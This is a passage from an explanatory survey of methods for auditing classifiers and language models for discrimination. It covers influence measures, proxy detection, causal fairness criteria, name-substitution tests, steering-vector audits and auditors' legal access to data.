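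They tested the basic version, which does not reuse answers, on three datasets. On about 1.5 million census records, the average loss of accuracy compared with the best linear explanation was 0.0057 at ε = 0.01 and 0.00026 at ε = 0.1. On film reviews at ε = 0.1, the five most influential words included an average of 3.9 of the five that LIME selected. These results are good but do not show that Shapley values in QII can be made private with as little loss of accuracy, because the method produces linear approximations and benefits from very large datasets.

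It also protects the training data only weakly, and the guarantee weakens as the explanations use more records. Stronger protection requires adding noise during training, which can make the classifier less accurate. In a test on film reviews, an ordinary neural network was 83.6% accurate. Networks trained privately were 81% accurate with an ε of 10, 74% with an ε of 2 and 52% with an ε of 0.5, which is barely better than guessing.

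*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) notes that a private explanation changes every time someone requests it. A rejected applicant who asked twice might see two different attributes at the top of the list and reasonably doubt both reports. If she asked many times, she could average the answers and remove most of the noise. The company can prevent both problems by storing the first report and resending it.

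## Testing a classifier for discrimination

An auditor can combine these measurements into a test for discrimination with four steps:

1. Measure the protected attribute's own influence on the decisions.
2. Measure the gap between the groups' outcome rates.
3. Find the attributes that drive the gap by replacing them, one at a time and in sets.
4. Judge whether the classifier's use of those attributes is justified.

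Under rule 2, which hires only men who can lift, the auditor finds direct use of gender at step 1. Under rule 1, which hires everyone who can lift, the auditor finds no direct use of gender at step 1 and traces the whole gap to lifting ability at step 3. The auditor then has to decide whether the job requires lifting that weight.

An influence measurement cannot determine whether a classifier's use of an attribute is discriminatory, because that is a legal or moral judgment. Datta and colleagues wrote in 2016 that QII is a diagnostic tool and "does not suggest any normative definition of fairness". Their example is the SAT, an American college admissions test. Most people accept its use, although scores may be a proxy for several protected attributes, and some universities have dropped it for that reason. Similarly, *Supervising Feature Influence* suggests that a lender may be justified in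 using income even if this favours one age group, but perhaps not in using age itself or ZIP code. The 2016 paper also leaves open whether it is discriminatory to give a classifier an applicant's gender if gender has no influence on its decisions, since supplying it might still be evidence of intent.

If the records lack the race data needed for step 2, auditors sometimes infer race from names and addresses. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) tested this on insurance data linked to North Carolina voter records. The errors varied with the racial composition and wealth of each ZIP code. Using inferred race can make a real disparity look smaller, even when most of the inferences are correct, and can also make a disparity appear where none exists.

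### A test with planted discrimination

Datta and colleagues tested their measure on discrimination they had added to the income data themselves. They gave each person a random ZIP code, marked some of the codes as discriminatory, and assigned the negative decision to everyone in the protected group who had one of those codes. As they increased the share of discriminatory codes, the influence of gender rose almost linearly, while the influence of marital status, which had been the highest, fell.

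In the hiring example, suppose the moving company follows rule 1 but rejects all women from a share *f* of ZIP codes, and that ZIP code is unrelated to gender and strength. Gender then matters only for applicants who can lift and live in those ZIP codes, and a random draw changes their gender half the time. The average chance that replacing gender changes a decision is therefore 0.40 × *f* × 0.50 = 0.20*f*. As *f* goes from 0 to 1, this chance rises linearly from 0 under rule 1 to 0.20 under rule 2, while the influence of lifting ability falls from 0.48 to 0.26 because strength no longer helps women from those ZIP codes.

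The experiment confirms that the measure grows in proportion to a known amount of direct discrimination. This is a useful check on the software, but the calculation shows that the definition almost guarantees the result. The experiment also does not test discrimination by proxy, such as redlining, in which a lender uses ZIP codes in place of race. The planted rule used the gender field itself, and the random ZIP codes carried no information about gender.

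### Discrimination without the protected attribute

Gender has zero measured influence on a classifier that never receives it as an input, however badly the classifier treats women. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with four versions of a bank's lending rule. To put numbers on them, suppose half of the applicants are white and live in ZIP codes W1 and W2, and the other half are black and live in B1 and B2. Each ZIP code has the same number of applicants, half of whom are keen to borrow.

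| The bank offers loans to | Influence of race on decisions | Influence of ZIP code on decisions | Racial gap | Influence of ZIP code on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants, using the race field | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Applicants in W1 and W2 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Applicants in W1 and B1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Keen applicants in W1 and W2, reluctant ones in B1 and B2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

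When the bank lends only in W1 and W2, race has no influence on its decisions, but ZIP code accounts for the whole gap in lending between racial groups. An auditor who knows each applicant's race and has black-box access to the classifier can find this with QII alone.

A single attribute can have a high influence on the gap without being associated with the protected attribute, although Datta and colleagues say in the 2016 paper that any attribute with a high influence must be a proxy, meaning that it has such an association. Suppose a firm has two equally large recruitment offices. One gives odd application numbers to women and even ones to men, and the other does the reverse. Neither the office nor the number is associated with gender, but together they reveal it, so a classifier could use them to hire only men. Randomising either one would remove the gap. An auditor who measured influence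 on the gap would therefore find a pair of inputs that they would miss by checking each attribute's association with gender.

Screening inputs for associations with a demographic group can also flag a classifier that treats the groups alike. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) proposes a consistent test of whether a feature is a strong enough proxy for a group to matter, even when the group is rare, and then adjusts the feature to weaken the association. This helps a developer choose inputs, but ZIP code reveals race equally well in all four versions of the lending rule, including the one that lends in W1 and B1 and treats the groups alike.

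The last version is the hardest to detect. The bank turns away every black applicant who is keen to borrow and hides this by offering loans to black applicants unlikely to accept. This version's figures are identical to those of the harmless rule above it. An auditor who compared only keen applicants would find a gap of 100 points, but she would have to think of dividing applicants that way. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) offers a way to search for such divisions by mapping where disparities are largest across the values of inputs such as income and age. It notes that the maps do not show the causal effects of those inputs on the classifier.

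### Indirect influence

In *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (2016), Adler, Falk and colleagues call an attribute's influence direct if the classifier uses the attribute itself and indirect if it uses related attributes. To measure both together, they alter every other attribute just enough that it no longer predicts the one under study. They then run the classifier on the altered data and measure how much its accuracy falls.

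For a numerical attribute and two groups, each person keeps their rank within their own group and gets the value midway between the two groups' values at that rank. For example, if a woman stronger than 70% of women can lift 30 kg, and a man stronger than 70% of men can lift 50 kg, the procedure changes both records to 40 kg. For a yes-or-no attribute, the procedure moves both groups' shares to their midpoint. In the hiring example, 20% of women and 60% of men can lift, so it brings both shares to 40% by changing ten women to "can lift" and ten men to "cannot lift". Rule 1's decision then changes for 20 of the 100 applicants, so gender has an indirect influence of 0.20, although its direct influence is zero.

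This figure compares the new decisions with the classifier's original ones rather than with the true outcomes. Adler and colleagues introduced this variant after accuracy gave erratic rankings on a set of German credit records.

One test of the method used artificial data in which one attribute was the row number, another was twice that number and a third was its negative. A decision tree trained on the data used only the row number. An earlier method, based on random shuffling, gave the other two attributes no influence. With the new method, obscuring any of the three left only 50% to 53% of decisions unchanged. Likewise, in the census income data, the two schooling columns received identical scores.

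Adler and colleagues criticise QII for ranking sex far below marital status and relationship in the income classifier, although the three are closely related. An auditor who wants to know how much the decisions depend on information about sex needs their method, which measures indirect influence. Someone who has to change the classifier needs to know which inputs it uses, and QII measures that.

The method assumes that obscuring attributes separately is enough, and Adler and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee it removes all the information. With the two recruitment offices, it would leave both the office and the application number unchanged, because neither on its own is associated with gender. It would therefore measure gender's influence as zero, even though the classifier hired only men.

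In *Disentangling Influence*, Marx, Phillips and colleagues (2019) address this by recoding the whole record at once, which also lets them measure indirect influence for one person. They train a neural network to split each record into the protected attribute and a code for everything else. A second network predicts the protected attribute from the code, and training continues until it cannot. A third network rebuilds the full record from the attribute and the code. Changing gender before rebuilding the record also changes whatever is correlated with gender in the data, and SHAP then measures the effect on the classifier's output.

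In the hiring example, the code could be a person's strength rank within their own sex. A woman at the median rank cannot lift the weight, but a man at the median rank can. Rule 1 would therefore reject her and accept the rebuilt record.

On the census income data, Marx and colleagues found substantially more influence for sex than they did by applying SHAP directly. They also tested a model that added two numbers, using data that included other versions of those numbers, such as their doubles and squares. With codes designed by hand, all versions of a number correctly received the same influence, and a random attribute received none. With codes learned by the networks, the results were noisier, and the random attribute appeared influential for some records.

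The method depends on how well the networks are trained, so the audit includes measurements of its errors. If the code still reveals the protected attribute, the audit may miss some indirect influence, which may have happened for some rare values in the income data. If the rebuilt records differ too much from the originals, the results may describe a different model. The scores for different attributes do not add up to the prediction, because each comes from a separate recoding.

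### Proxy use

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues look for discrimination inside the program. They define proxy use as an intermediate calculation that is strongly associated with the protected attribute and influences the final decision. In the last version of the lending rule, the step that checks whether an applicant lives in B1 or B2 meets both conditions. The harmless rule checks whether the applicant lives in W1 or B1, which reveals nothing about race.

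They measure influence with QII, by replacing the result of the calculation with its result for a random person. They measure the association between the result *X* and the protected attribute *Z* as

1 − [H(X | Z) + H(Z | X)] / H(X, Z)

Here H(X | Z) is the uncertainty about *X* that remains once *Z* is known, and H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about the pair. The measure is 0 if *X* and *Z* are independent and 1 if each perfectly predicts the other. Prediction has to work both ways because a large enough set of inputs can usually predict any protected attribute. In the lending example, the full ZIP code predicts race perfectly, but it is not a perfect proxy because race does not identify the ZIP code. Small values can matter, since the association between gender and lifting ability in the hiring example is only 0.067 even though men are three times as likely as women to be able to lift.

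A test for proxy use has to look inside the program, because no definition of proxy use based only on inputs and outputs can meet four reasonable conditions. Using the protected attribute directly should count as proxy use, and so should using a perfect predictor in its place. Adding an input that the program ignores should make no difference, and inputs unrelated to the attribute should never count. Suppose a program accepts people whose recorded race differs from the race implied by their ZIP code, and ZIP code predicts race perfectly. If a developer replaces the race field with the guess from the ZIP code, the program compares the guess with itself and rejects everyone. This must count as proxy use under the first two conditions but can't under the other two, because the output no longer depends on any input.

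The detection algorithm checks every calculation in the program and reports those that exceed chosen thresholds for both association and influence. A person then decides which are unacceptable. For each of these, the repair algorithm tries replacing the calculation, or a part of the program close to it, with a constant. It keeps the replacement that brings association or influence below the threshold with the smallest loss of accuracy, and repeats the process until no unacceptable proxy use remains.

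The repair was tested on a decision tree trained on the census income data without gender. The tree's first question was about relationship, whose categories include "husband" and "wife", and it was both influential and closely associated with gender. The repair left this question in place and replaced a later one about education with a constant, which greatly reduced the influence of the relationship question.

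In another decision tree, trained on 125 Japanese credit applications, joblessness had the strongest association with gender, at 0.020. Using joblessness could be acceptable, since having a job is relevant to repaying a loan. In the promotion rules from *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a US Supreme Court case about 118 firefighters in New Haven, the association between race and the final decisions was 0.044. It was higher for each rank's rule separately, at 0.051 for lieutenants and 0.060 for captains. No minority candidate qualified for promotion to lieutenant, and combining the two ranks partly concealed this.

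A companion paper, *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), shows why deleting a proxy may not work. The researchers treated marital status as the protected attribute and removed the relationship column, which gave nearly the same information. The retrained tree combined age, sex and capital losses into a new proxy, whose association and influence were both 0.1.

The companion paper also tested detection by inserting a tree that predicted students' alcohol use into random places in a tree that predicted their grades. The algorithm found the inserted tree every time, but this was guaranteed because it checks every calculation, so the test of the repair was more informative. The repair changed more decisions when the inserted tree had more influence, and removing a minor proxy changed few.

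The main extra requirement is access to the program itself, which outside auditors often lack. The search can also become impractical, because the number of calculations to check in a logistic regression grows exponentially with its size. It can miss many weak proxies that are influential only together, and a developer could evade it by rewriting the program.

### Causal models

The survey *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) concludes that the term has no single clear definition and that existing definitions depend on statistics, causes or intentions. Causal definitions require a model of how the protected attribute affects people's lives, not just of how the classifier responds to its inputs.

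Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, start with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows show what affects what. The analyst labels an attribute "resolving" if she accepts its use even though the protected attribute affects it. For example, women once had a lower overall admission rate than men at the University of California, Berkeley, because they applied to more competitive departments. After adjusting for department, their rate was slightly higher. If choice of department is a resolving attribute, the lower overall rate is not evidence of discrimination. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that, in general, an analyst cannot determine from observed data alone whether a classifier discriminates in this sense.

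Alternatively, the analyst can label an attribute as a proxy that should not affect decisions. A classifier is then free of proxy discrimination if setting the proxy to a different value, and letting the change affect other attributes, does not change the distribution of decisions. Suppose a lender's score is *a* × P + *b* × X, where P is the proxy and each extra point of P raises X by β. An extra point of P changes the score by *a* + *b*β, so the lender can remove the effect by setting *a* to −*b*β. Dropping P from the formula would bring back its effect through X. With P included, QII would show that P directly influences the score, and an auditor might object to that.

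*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) requires that each person's chance of a given decision would be the same if they had belonged to a different group and their other attributes had changed as a result. In one of its examples, aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. People of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that ignores race and charges more for red cars overcharges this group, even though race has zero measured influence on its prices. An insurer that uses both car colour and race can allow for the group's preference and estimate aggression fairly.

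Kusner and colleagues also predicted the first-year grades of 21,790 American law students. Predictions from all the attributes had a typical error of 0.873, and leaving out race and sex raised it to 0.894. The predictions made without race and sex still changed when the researchers simulated the same students with a different race, because test scores and earlier grades carried the effects of race. Two models designed to be counterfactually fair had errors of 0.929 and 0.918.

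These methods are reliable only if their causal models are correct. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) notes that both of Kilbertus and colleagues' criteria need a valid graph. Kusner and colleagues add that some of their assumptions are impossible to test, even with experiments on every variable. The result also depends on the criterion chosen. Rule 1 passes if the analyst accepts lifting ability as a resolving attribute, but it is not counterfactually fair if any of the rejected women would have been able to lift had she been a man.

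*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) makes the judgment about merit explicit through a mapping that matches people of equal aptitude in different groups. The method then uses logic to identify the attributes that acted as unjustified proxies in a particular decision. The paper demonstrates this on examples from the German credit data. Someone has to supply the mapping, so people who disagree about merit will disagree about which attributes were unjustified proxies.

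### Auditing individual hiring decisions

Jay Barach's *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, published in August 2026, applies direct replacement to applicant tracking systems, the software that employers use to screen candidates. Barach had no access to a commercial system, so he trained logistic regressions on the census income data, treating a high income as advancing to the next stage of hiring, and on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants.

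The auditor changes a person's protected attributes to the values of the group with the better outcomes, instead of drawing them at random, and runs the classifier again. For the income data, the protected attributes were sex, race and whether the person was at least 40. Education, weekly hours and type of employer counted as merit and stayed the same.

| | Income data | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that changed | 8.0% | 2.7% |
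| People rejected who would otherwise have advanced | 0.90% | 2.65% |
| Ratio of outcome rates before correction | 0.078 (sex), 0.386 (race) | 0.645 (race) |
| Ratio after correcting every changed decision | 0.449 (sex), 0.582 (race) | 0.703 (race) |

None of the corrected ratios reaches the 0.80 that the 80% rule requires. Barach attributes this to proxies among the merit attributes, since education and working hours are also correlated with the protected attributes. The audit holds the merit attributes fixed, so it cannot detect discrimination that works through them. For example, it would find no discrimination under rule 1.

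The improvement on the income data also has a drawback that the paper does not mention: fewer people would advance. Of all decisions, 8.0% changed, but only 0.90% went from rejection to acceptance, and the other 7.1% went from acceptance to rejection. Correcting all of these decisions would cut the share of people who advance from 12.8% to about 6.6%.

Barach reports that ranking decisions by the change in score identifies the changed ones very well. The ranking scores 0.963 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.672 for picking members of disadvantaged groups. Reviewing the top 5% of decisions finds 55% of the people wrongly rejected, compared with 6% when reviewers choose by group. These figures are less impressive than they look because the audit defines a wrongful rejection by its own replacement test, so anyone who has run the test could simply list the 0.90%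 who were wrongly rejected.

Replacing several attributes at once also makes the results hard to interpret. Men's real attributes raised their scores by an average of 7.5 points relative to the replacement values. Their sex cannot explain this, because the replacement value for sex was also "male". The increase presumably came from age, since older people in the income data tend to earn more. To measure the effect of sex, an auditor should replace it separately.

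The written explanations have a similar weakness. One rejected applicant's score rose from 28.1 to 66.3 after the replacement, enough to advance. The explanation attributed 9.8 points to sex, 7.2 to age and 4.5 to race, a total of only 21.5 points of the roughly 38-point increase. The explanation was based on a linear approximation of the scoring model, not on the model itself.

*KAISEN* (2026), a system for auditing models that predict medical risk, replaces a group's proxy attributes with values from a reference group and measures how much the predictions change. Predictions may also change for legitimate reasons, such as a real difference in risk, so it subtracts the change found in a matched control for the same disease that was built without any disparity. Someone auditing a deployed hiring classifier would rarely have such a control, because it requires data known to be free of discrimination.

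## Attributes in text and images

QII needs inputs that an analyst can replace separately and that mean the same thing in every record. A gender column meets both conditions, but pixels and words usually do not. Datta and colleagues left inputs that lack "well understood semantics" to future work, giving image recognition, speech recognition and video surveillance as examples. A car's roof covers different pixels in each photograph. Replacing one pixel with the same pixel from another photograph will rarely change the classification, and replacing a large block produces a picture unlike any real one.

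Text has a related problem. Suppose the moving company replaces its application form with CVs and uses a language model, a program trained to generate text, to read them. One CV might give the name Emily, quote a reference that calls her "she", and mention a women's rowing team. No single field contains her gender, so the analyst has no column to shuffle.

A CV can reveal an applicant's gender even without a name. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), Tan, Khoo and colleagues created 4,100 CVs without names and varied only the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. Language models classified the applicants' gender with F1 scores between 0.911 and 0.980, where 1 is perfect. The researchers chose the cues from common stereotypes, such as baking for women and building computers for men, so real CVs may reveal less. But very slight cues can also reveal gender. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*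 (2026), a study of German CVs written by language models, the gender-neutral word *Fachkraft* ("specialist") still distinguished the women's CVs after anonymisation.

A model that can infer an attribute does not necessarily use it. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, gave nine models 620 CVs containing cues to the applicant's cultural background. The models identified the intended background 76% of the time on average. But when they scored the CVs for a job, any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was below 0.13 points out of 100.

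### Influence inside an image classifier

Two of QII's inventors, Sen and Anupam Datta, helped extend it to images. *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen and colleagues, 2018) measures the influence of units inside a neural network instead of the influence of pixels. A network processes an image in layers of units, and each unit outputs a number called its activation. A unit in a later layer may respond to wheels, for example, wherever they appear in the picture.

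The analyst chooses a layer, a quantity of interest and a distribution of interest. The quantity could be the network's score for "sports car". The distribution is the set of images to average over, such as a single photograph, all photographs of sports cars or the whole dataset. The influence of unit *j* is then

the average, over images x from the distribution, of ∂g/∂zⱼ at z = h(x)

Here *h* turns an image into the activations *z* of the chosen layer, and *g* turns those activations into the quantity of interest. The derivative ∂g/∂zⱼ is the rate at which the quantity changes when unit *j*'s activation changes very slightly.

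Unlike QII, this method replaces nothing, so the network processes only real images, never implausible ones. But a derivative measures the effect of a tiny change, which may not reveal the effect of a large one. Suppose a score rises with a unit's activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. For an image with an activation of 3, the derivative is zero, although switching the unit off would lower the score.

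Leino and colleagues tested whether the most influential units were enough to recognise a class of object. They used a layer of 4,096 units in VGG16, a network that classifies photographs. For each of five randomly chosen classes, they kept the units with the strongest positive and negative influence on the class score and set the rest to zero. The share of chainsaw pictures that the network recognised rose from 14% to 71%, and the share of pelican pictures rose from 65% to 95%. The reduced networks gave no false positives. They used less than a quarter of the units, and as few as 1% could match the original network.

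The researchers tried many different numbers of units and reported the best results, so the improvements are probably somewhat overstated. But they did the same when they chose units by average activation, and that raised recognition only to 21% for chainsaws and 79% for pelicans. A unit can be highly active without having much effect on the classification.

In another experiment, the quantity of interest was the score for "sports car" minus the score for "convertible". The most influential unit responded mainly to the car's hard top, which is a sensible way to tell the two apart. The calculation identified the unit, but a person had to look at the highlighted pixels to see that it was responding to a roof. An auditor concerned about gender, by contrast, starts with the concept and has to find a way to change it in the input.

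### Substitution tests on language models

The simplest way to measure an attribute's influence in text is to edit the text. In a substitution test, the auditor makes copies of a CV that differ only in the name or a stated attribute, gives each copy to the model and compares the outcome rates. Economists have long tested employers this way by sending them fictitious applications.

The result is closely related to single-attribute influence. Let F be the share of CVs the model accepts when they carry women's names, and M the share it accepts when the same CVs carry men's names. The test reports M − F. In QII, the analyst would draw each new name at random. If half of the available names were women's, the women's rate would change from F to (F + M)/2, so the influence of the name on that rate would be

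F − (F + M)/2 = −(M − F)/2

The substitution test gives a figure twice as large because it always switches the group.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested each of 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applicant profiles, using about 6,000 real American job postings. The profiles in a pair were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White name. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, selected applicants with White names for an interview 2.12 percentage points more often. The 13 newer models showed either no clear gap or a gap in favour of Black names, which reached 3.01 points in Llama-3.1-8B. In a similar comparison of men and women, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while most newer models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

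Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models. Only one model came from the older generation, so the evidence for a general reversal is weak. They suggest that later training to make models behave well caused the change, but they did not test this.

The gaps also understate how often changing the name changed the decision. GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers for 1,396 pairs, favouring the White name in 953 and the Black name in 443. That difference of 510 pairs accounts for the 2.12-point gap. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers for 3,643 pairs, or 15%, but most of these cancelled out because they favoured different groups. Some of the changes may have come from the particular names rather than from race. Comparing pairs of names from the same group would show how many.

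Newer models may show smaller gaps. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the models shortlisted 56% of applicants, and the rate was 0.2 percentage points lower for Black names than for White names (95% confidence interval from 0.5 points lower to 0.2 points higher). When the models ranked four candidates, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places on average, at least as much as any group's name did.

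### Names, other cues and wording

Changing a name is not the same as changing a gender or race column. Vohra and Ravikiran point out that names also suggest social class, which their test cannot separate from race. Changing the name also leaves the rest of the CV unchanged. If the moving company's model rejected everyone who mentioned a women's rowing team, changing Emily to Greg would have no effect, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that gender did not affect the model's decisions.

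A name may also be too weak a signal. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared names with dialect, earlier conversations and explicit statements of identity, using 14.8 million prompts that asked three models for medical, salary or legal advice. When the prompt stated that the user was Black, Llama-3.1 8B and GPT-5.2 identified the user's race correctly 99% of the time. When it gave only a typically Black first name, the two models did so between 5% and 36% of the time. A test based on names may therefore find no gap because the model has not associated the name with a race.

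In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues gave racial differences in opposite directions. An auditor who used only one cue would have found a different direction from the majority of cues in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender. These figures come from advice tasks and may not hold for hiring, but they are a good reason to use more than one cue.

The rest of the prompt matters too. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found little bias with simple hiring prompts that included instructions not to discriminate. When they added a real company's name and a description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points, favouring Black and female candidates. By contrast, Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions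 in two ways and found no effect on the racial difference. New information in the prompt may matter more than new phrasing, so an auditor should use the employer's own prompt.

Limiting the answers a model may give can create an apparent gap between groups. When Chen and Xiao made models choose between two CVs, minority candidates appeared to be selected at only 0.39 times the rate of Anglo candidates, far below the 80% rule's threshold. The models mostly picked whichever CV came first. When they were allowed to declare a tie, most did so at least 94% of the time, and the apparent disadvantage disappeared.

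Language models can also answer the same prompt differently on different runs. This increases the number of changed decisions, although random changes tend to cancel out in the difference between two groups' rates. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, recommend measuring how often answers change when the prompt stays the same, and using several names per group. In their larger study, which covered 17 models in 24 configurations, none of 1,386 comparisons between patients was significant after correction. An audit of one configuration is weak evidence about another, because the configurations recommended the high opioid dose for the same White male patients in anywhere from 6% to 93% of responses.

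### Changing a model's internal representation

An auditor with access to a model's internals can try to change the attribute there instead of in the text. The activations in a layer are a list of numbers that define a point in a space with many dimensions. Some concepts correspond roughly to directions in this space, so moving the point along a gender direction makes the model process the text as if it were about someone more masculine or more feminine.

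Karvonen and Marks found such directions by subtracting the average activations for one group from those for another. They set every candidate's position along the race and gender directions to the midpoint between the groups. This reduced the gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1 point. In QII's terms, they replaced an internal attribute with a fixed reference value, and the attribute's influence on the gap is the amount by which the gap shrank. The method also reduced gaps when a college affiliation was the only sign of race in the CV, which a name substitution would have missed.

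Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, turned this kind of intervention into an audit. They first remove explicit mentions of the attribute from the text. Then they change the activations *h* in one layer to

h′ = h − ρv̂ + λv

Here *v* is the attribute's direction, called a steering vector, and *v̂* is the same direction with length 1. Subtracting ρ*v̂* moves the text to a neutral position. Adding λ*v* moves it towards one of the groups, with λ running from −1 (masculine, for example) to 1 (feminine) in steps of 0.2. The sensitivity score is the slope of the line that best fits the outcomes, which is the average change in the outcome when λ rises by 1.

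They tried this on four simulated decisions and compared it with changing the text:

| Task | Material | Outcome | Signal changed in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal trial | 500 pairs of sentences attributed to defendants | Conviction, death penalty | African American or mainstream white dialect |
| Credit scoring | 1,000 German loan applicants | Probability of a "bad" rating | Stated gender |
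| College admission | Constructed applicant profiles | Probability of admission | First name |
| Medical diagnosis | Medical exam questions | Probability of the correct answer | Stated gender or ethnicity |

The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, along with specialised models for law, finance and medicine. All are small compared with the leading commercial models, whose internals outside auditors usually cannot change.

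Both methods found little bias in most of the admissions and medical tests. In credit scoring, steering often revealed a larger effect than stating the applicant's gender did. Cyberey and colleagues checked this by adding first names to the profiles instead. The table gives the results in percentage points, and a negative figure means femininity lowered the probability of a bad rating.

| Model | Gender stated | Names given almost only to one sex | Steering |
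|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | +1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.30 or −1.78 | −0.91 | −1.17 |

The paper gives two different figures for Qwen with gender stated. The results with names agree with the steering results on the direction of the effect, including for the finance model, where the results with gender stated pointed the other way. The sizes are harder to compare because the text figures are differences between women and men, while the steering figures are changes per unit of λ, and the size of that unit depends on how the researchers scaled the vector.

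The trial results are more troubling because the two methods had opposite effects. Steering towards the Black end raised the conviction rate in all four models, by up to 20 points in the legal model, Saul-7B. Stating that the defendant was Black lowered it in all four, by 15 points in Saul-7B. Cyberey and colleagues regard steering as more reliable because a second vector, derived from different texts, shifted the rate in the same direction as the first. However, the second vector changed Saul-7B's rate by less than 5 points. The first vector was derived from different sentences in the same dialect collections as the test cases, so it may also represent informal language. The response to stated race is also real behaviour, since people use the model by giving it text.

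The audit is valid only if steering changes the intended attribute and nothing else. In one check, names that parents gave more often to girls lay further towards the feminine end of the gender vector, with correlations between 0.70 and 0.82. This shows that the vector represents gender, but it could also represent other attributes.

For the second part, Cyberey and colleagues used the first-order Sobol' index, the share of the variation in a model's outputs that one input explains by itself. If steering didn't change how the model used credit history, for example, the index for credit history should stay the same. In credit scoring, steering changed the indices of the five most important inputs by at most 0.01, compared with 0.02 for stating gender and 0.07 for adding names. In admissions, it changed the index for grades by up to 0.05, compared with 0.03 for adding names and 0.06 for stating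 gender and race.

These results suggest that steering did not greatly disturb the model's use of the other inputs. But the index cannot detect a change that affects everyone equally. If the gender vector also contained information about creditworthiness, steering might lower every applicant's probability of a bad rating by 5 percentage points. The variation between applicants would stay the same, and so would every index, but an auditor would attribute all 5 points to gender. To check for this, the auditor could steer with unrelated vectors of the same length and see whether the ratings move just as much.

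## Using the results to hold decision-makers to account

An influence figure helps hold a company to account only if someone with a reason to look for problems can measure or check it. The company can run the method most easily, because it has the classifier and the records and can repeat the measurement whenever the classifier changes. Regulators and outside auditors depend on what the company gives them or what the law lets them demand.

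### Who can run the method

Even the company may lack the data it needs, because measuring a racial gap requires knowing each person's race, and EU law restricts the use of such data. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lets companies process sensitive data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias, provided that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. Under EU law, sensitive data includes race, religion and health, but not gender. One condition is that no other party may receive or access the data. A lender could therefore measure the racial gap itself but apparently could not give the race data to an outside auditor.

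Regulators can have strong investigative powers. In 2019, customers complained that Apple Card gave women lower credit limits than men with similar finances. Cickovic and Serafino use this case to show what attribution methods struggle to explain, since gender was not an explicit input. New York's Department of Financial Services obtained data on nearly 400,000 applicants and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. Such investigations are unusual. In *Access Denied* (2025), Zaccour, Binns and Rocher note that data protection authorities may have the legal power to audit algorithms but often lack the resources, and typically investigate in other ways.

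Under the EU's AI Act, as amended by the Omnibus, bodies that enforce equality law can request documentation about an AI system through the market surveillance authority. They cannot query the classifier with documentation alone, but they can ask that authority to organise technical testing if the documentation is insufficient. The Commission's AI Office can order companies to provide access to the systems it supervises, and can appoint independent auditors to help.

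Outside auditors usually have the least access. Zaccour and colleagues say that companies grant access mainly on their own terms, not according to what the audit requires. They simulated audits of a reoffending classifier and a healthcare coverage classifier at three levels of access, none of which is enough for QII.

| What the auditor receives | Can she measure the gap between groups? | Can she measure influence? |
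|---|---|---|
| Aggregated statistics | Yes, if they are broken down by group | No |
| Individual records with the classifier's decisions | Yes | No, because the altered records have no decisions |
| Individual records without the decisions | Only by estimating the missing decisions | No |

Zaccour and colleagues simulated auditors who only had to compare groups' results, one of the simplest tasks in an audit. They found that common ways of protecting privacy, such as removing or anonymising parts of the data, could still greatly increase the error when auditors worked from individual records.

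An auditor who has applicants' records and the classifier's decisions can train a copy of the classifier, known as a shadow model, and measure an attribute's influence on the copy's decisions. The result may not apply to the original, because two models can agree about almost every real applicant and still respond very differently to altered records.

An auditor who can query the classifier but has no real records can reach the wrong conclusion by testing it on data from a different population. Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025), in *P2NIA*, trained an income model on Californians, for whom the gap between men's and women's outcome rates was 0.01. They then estimated the gap using people from each of the other states in their data, with an average error of about 0.13. With data from any of six states, including Nebraska and Utah, the auditor would have been wrong about whether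 the gap was below 0.20. They derive this limit from the 80% rule, although that rule concerns a ratio rather than a difference. They also prove that the error in the gap can be as large as the statistical distance between the two populations.

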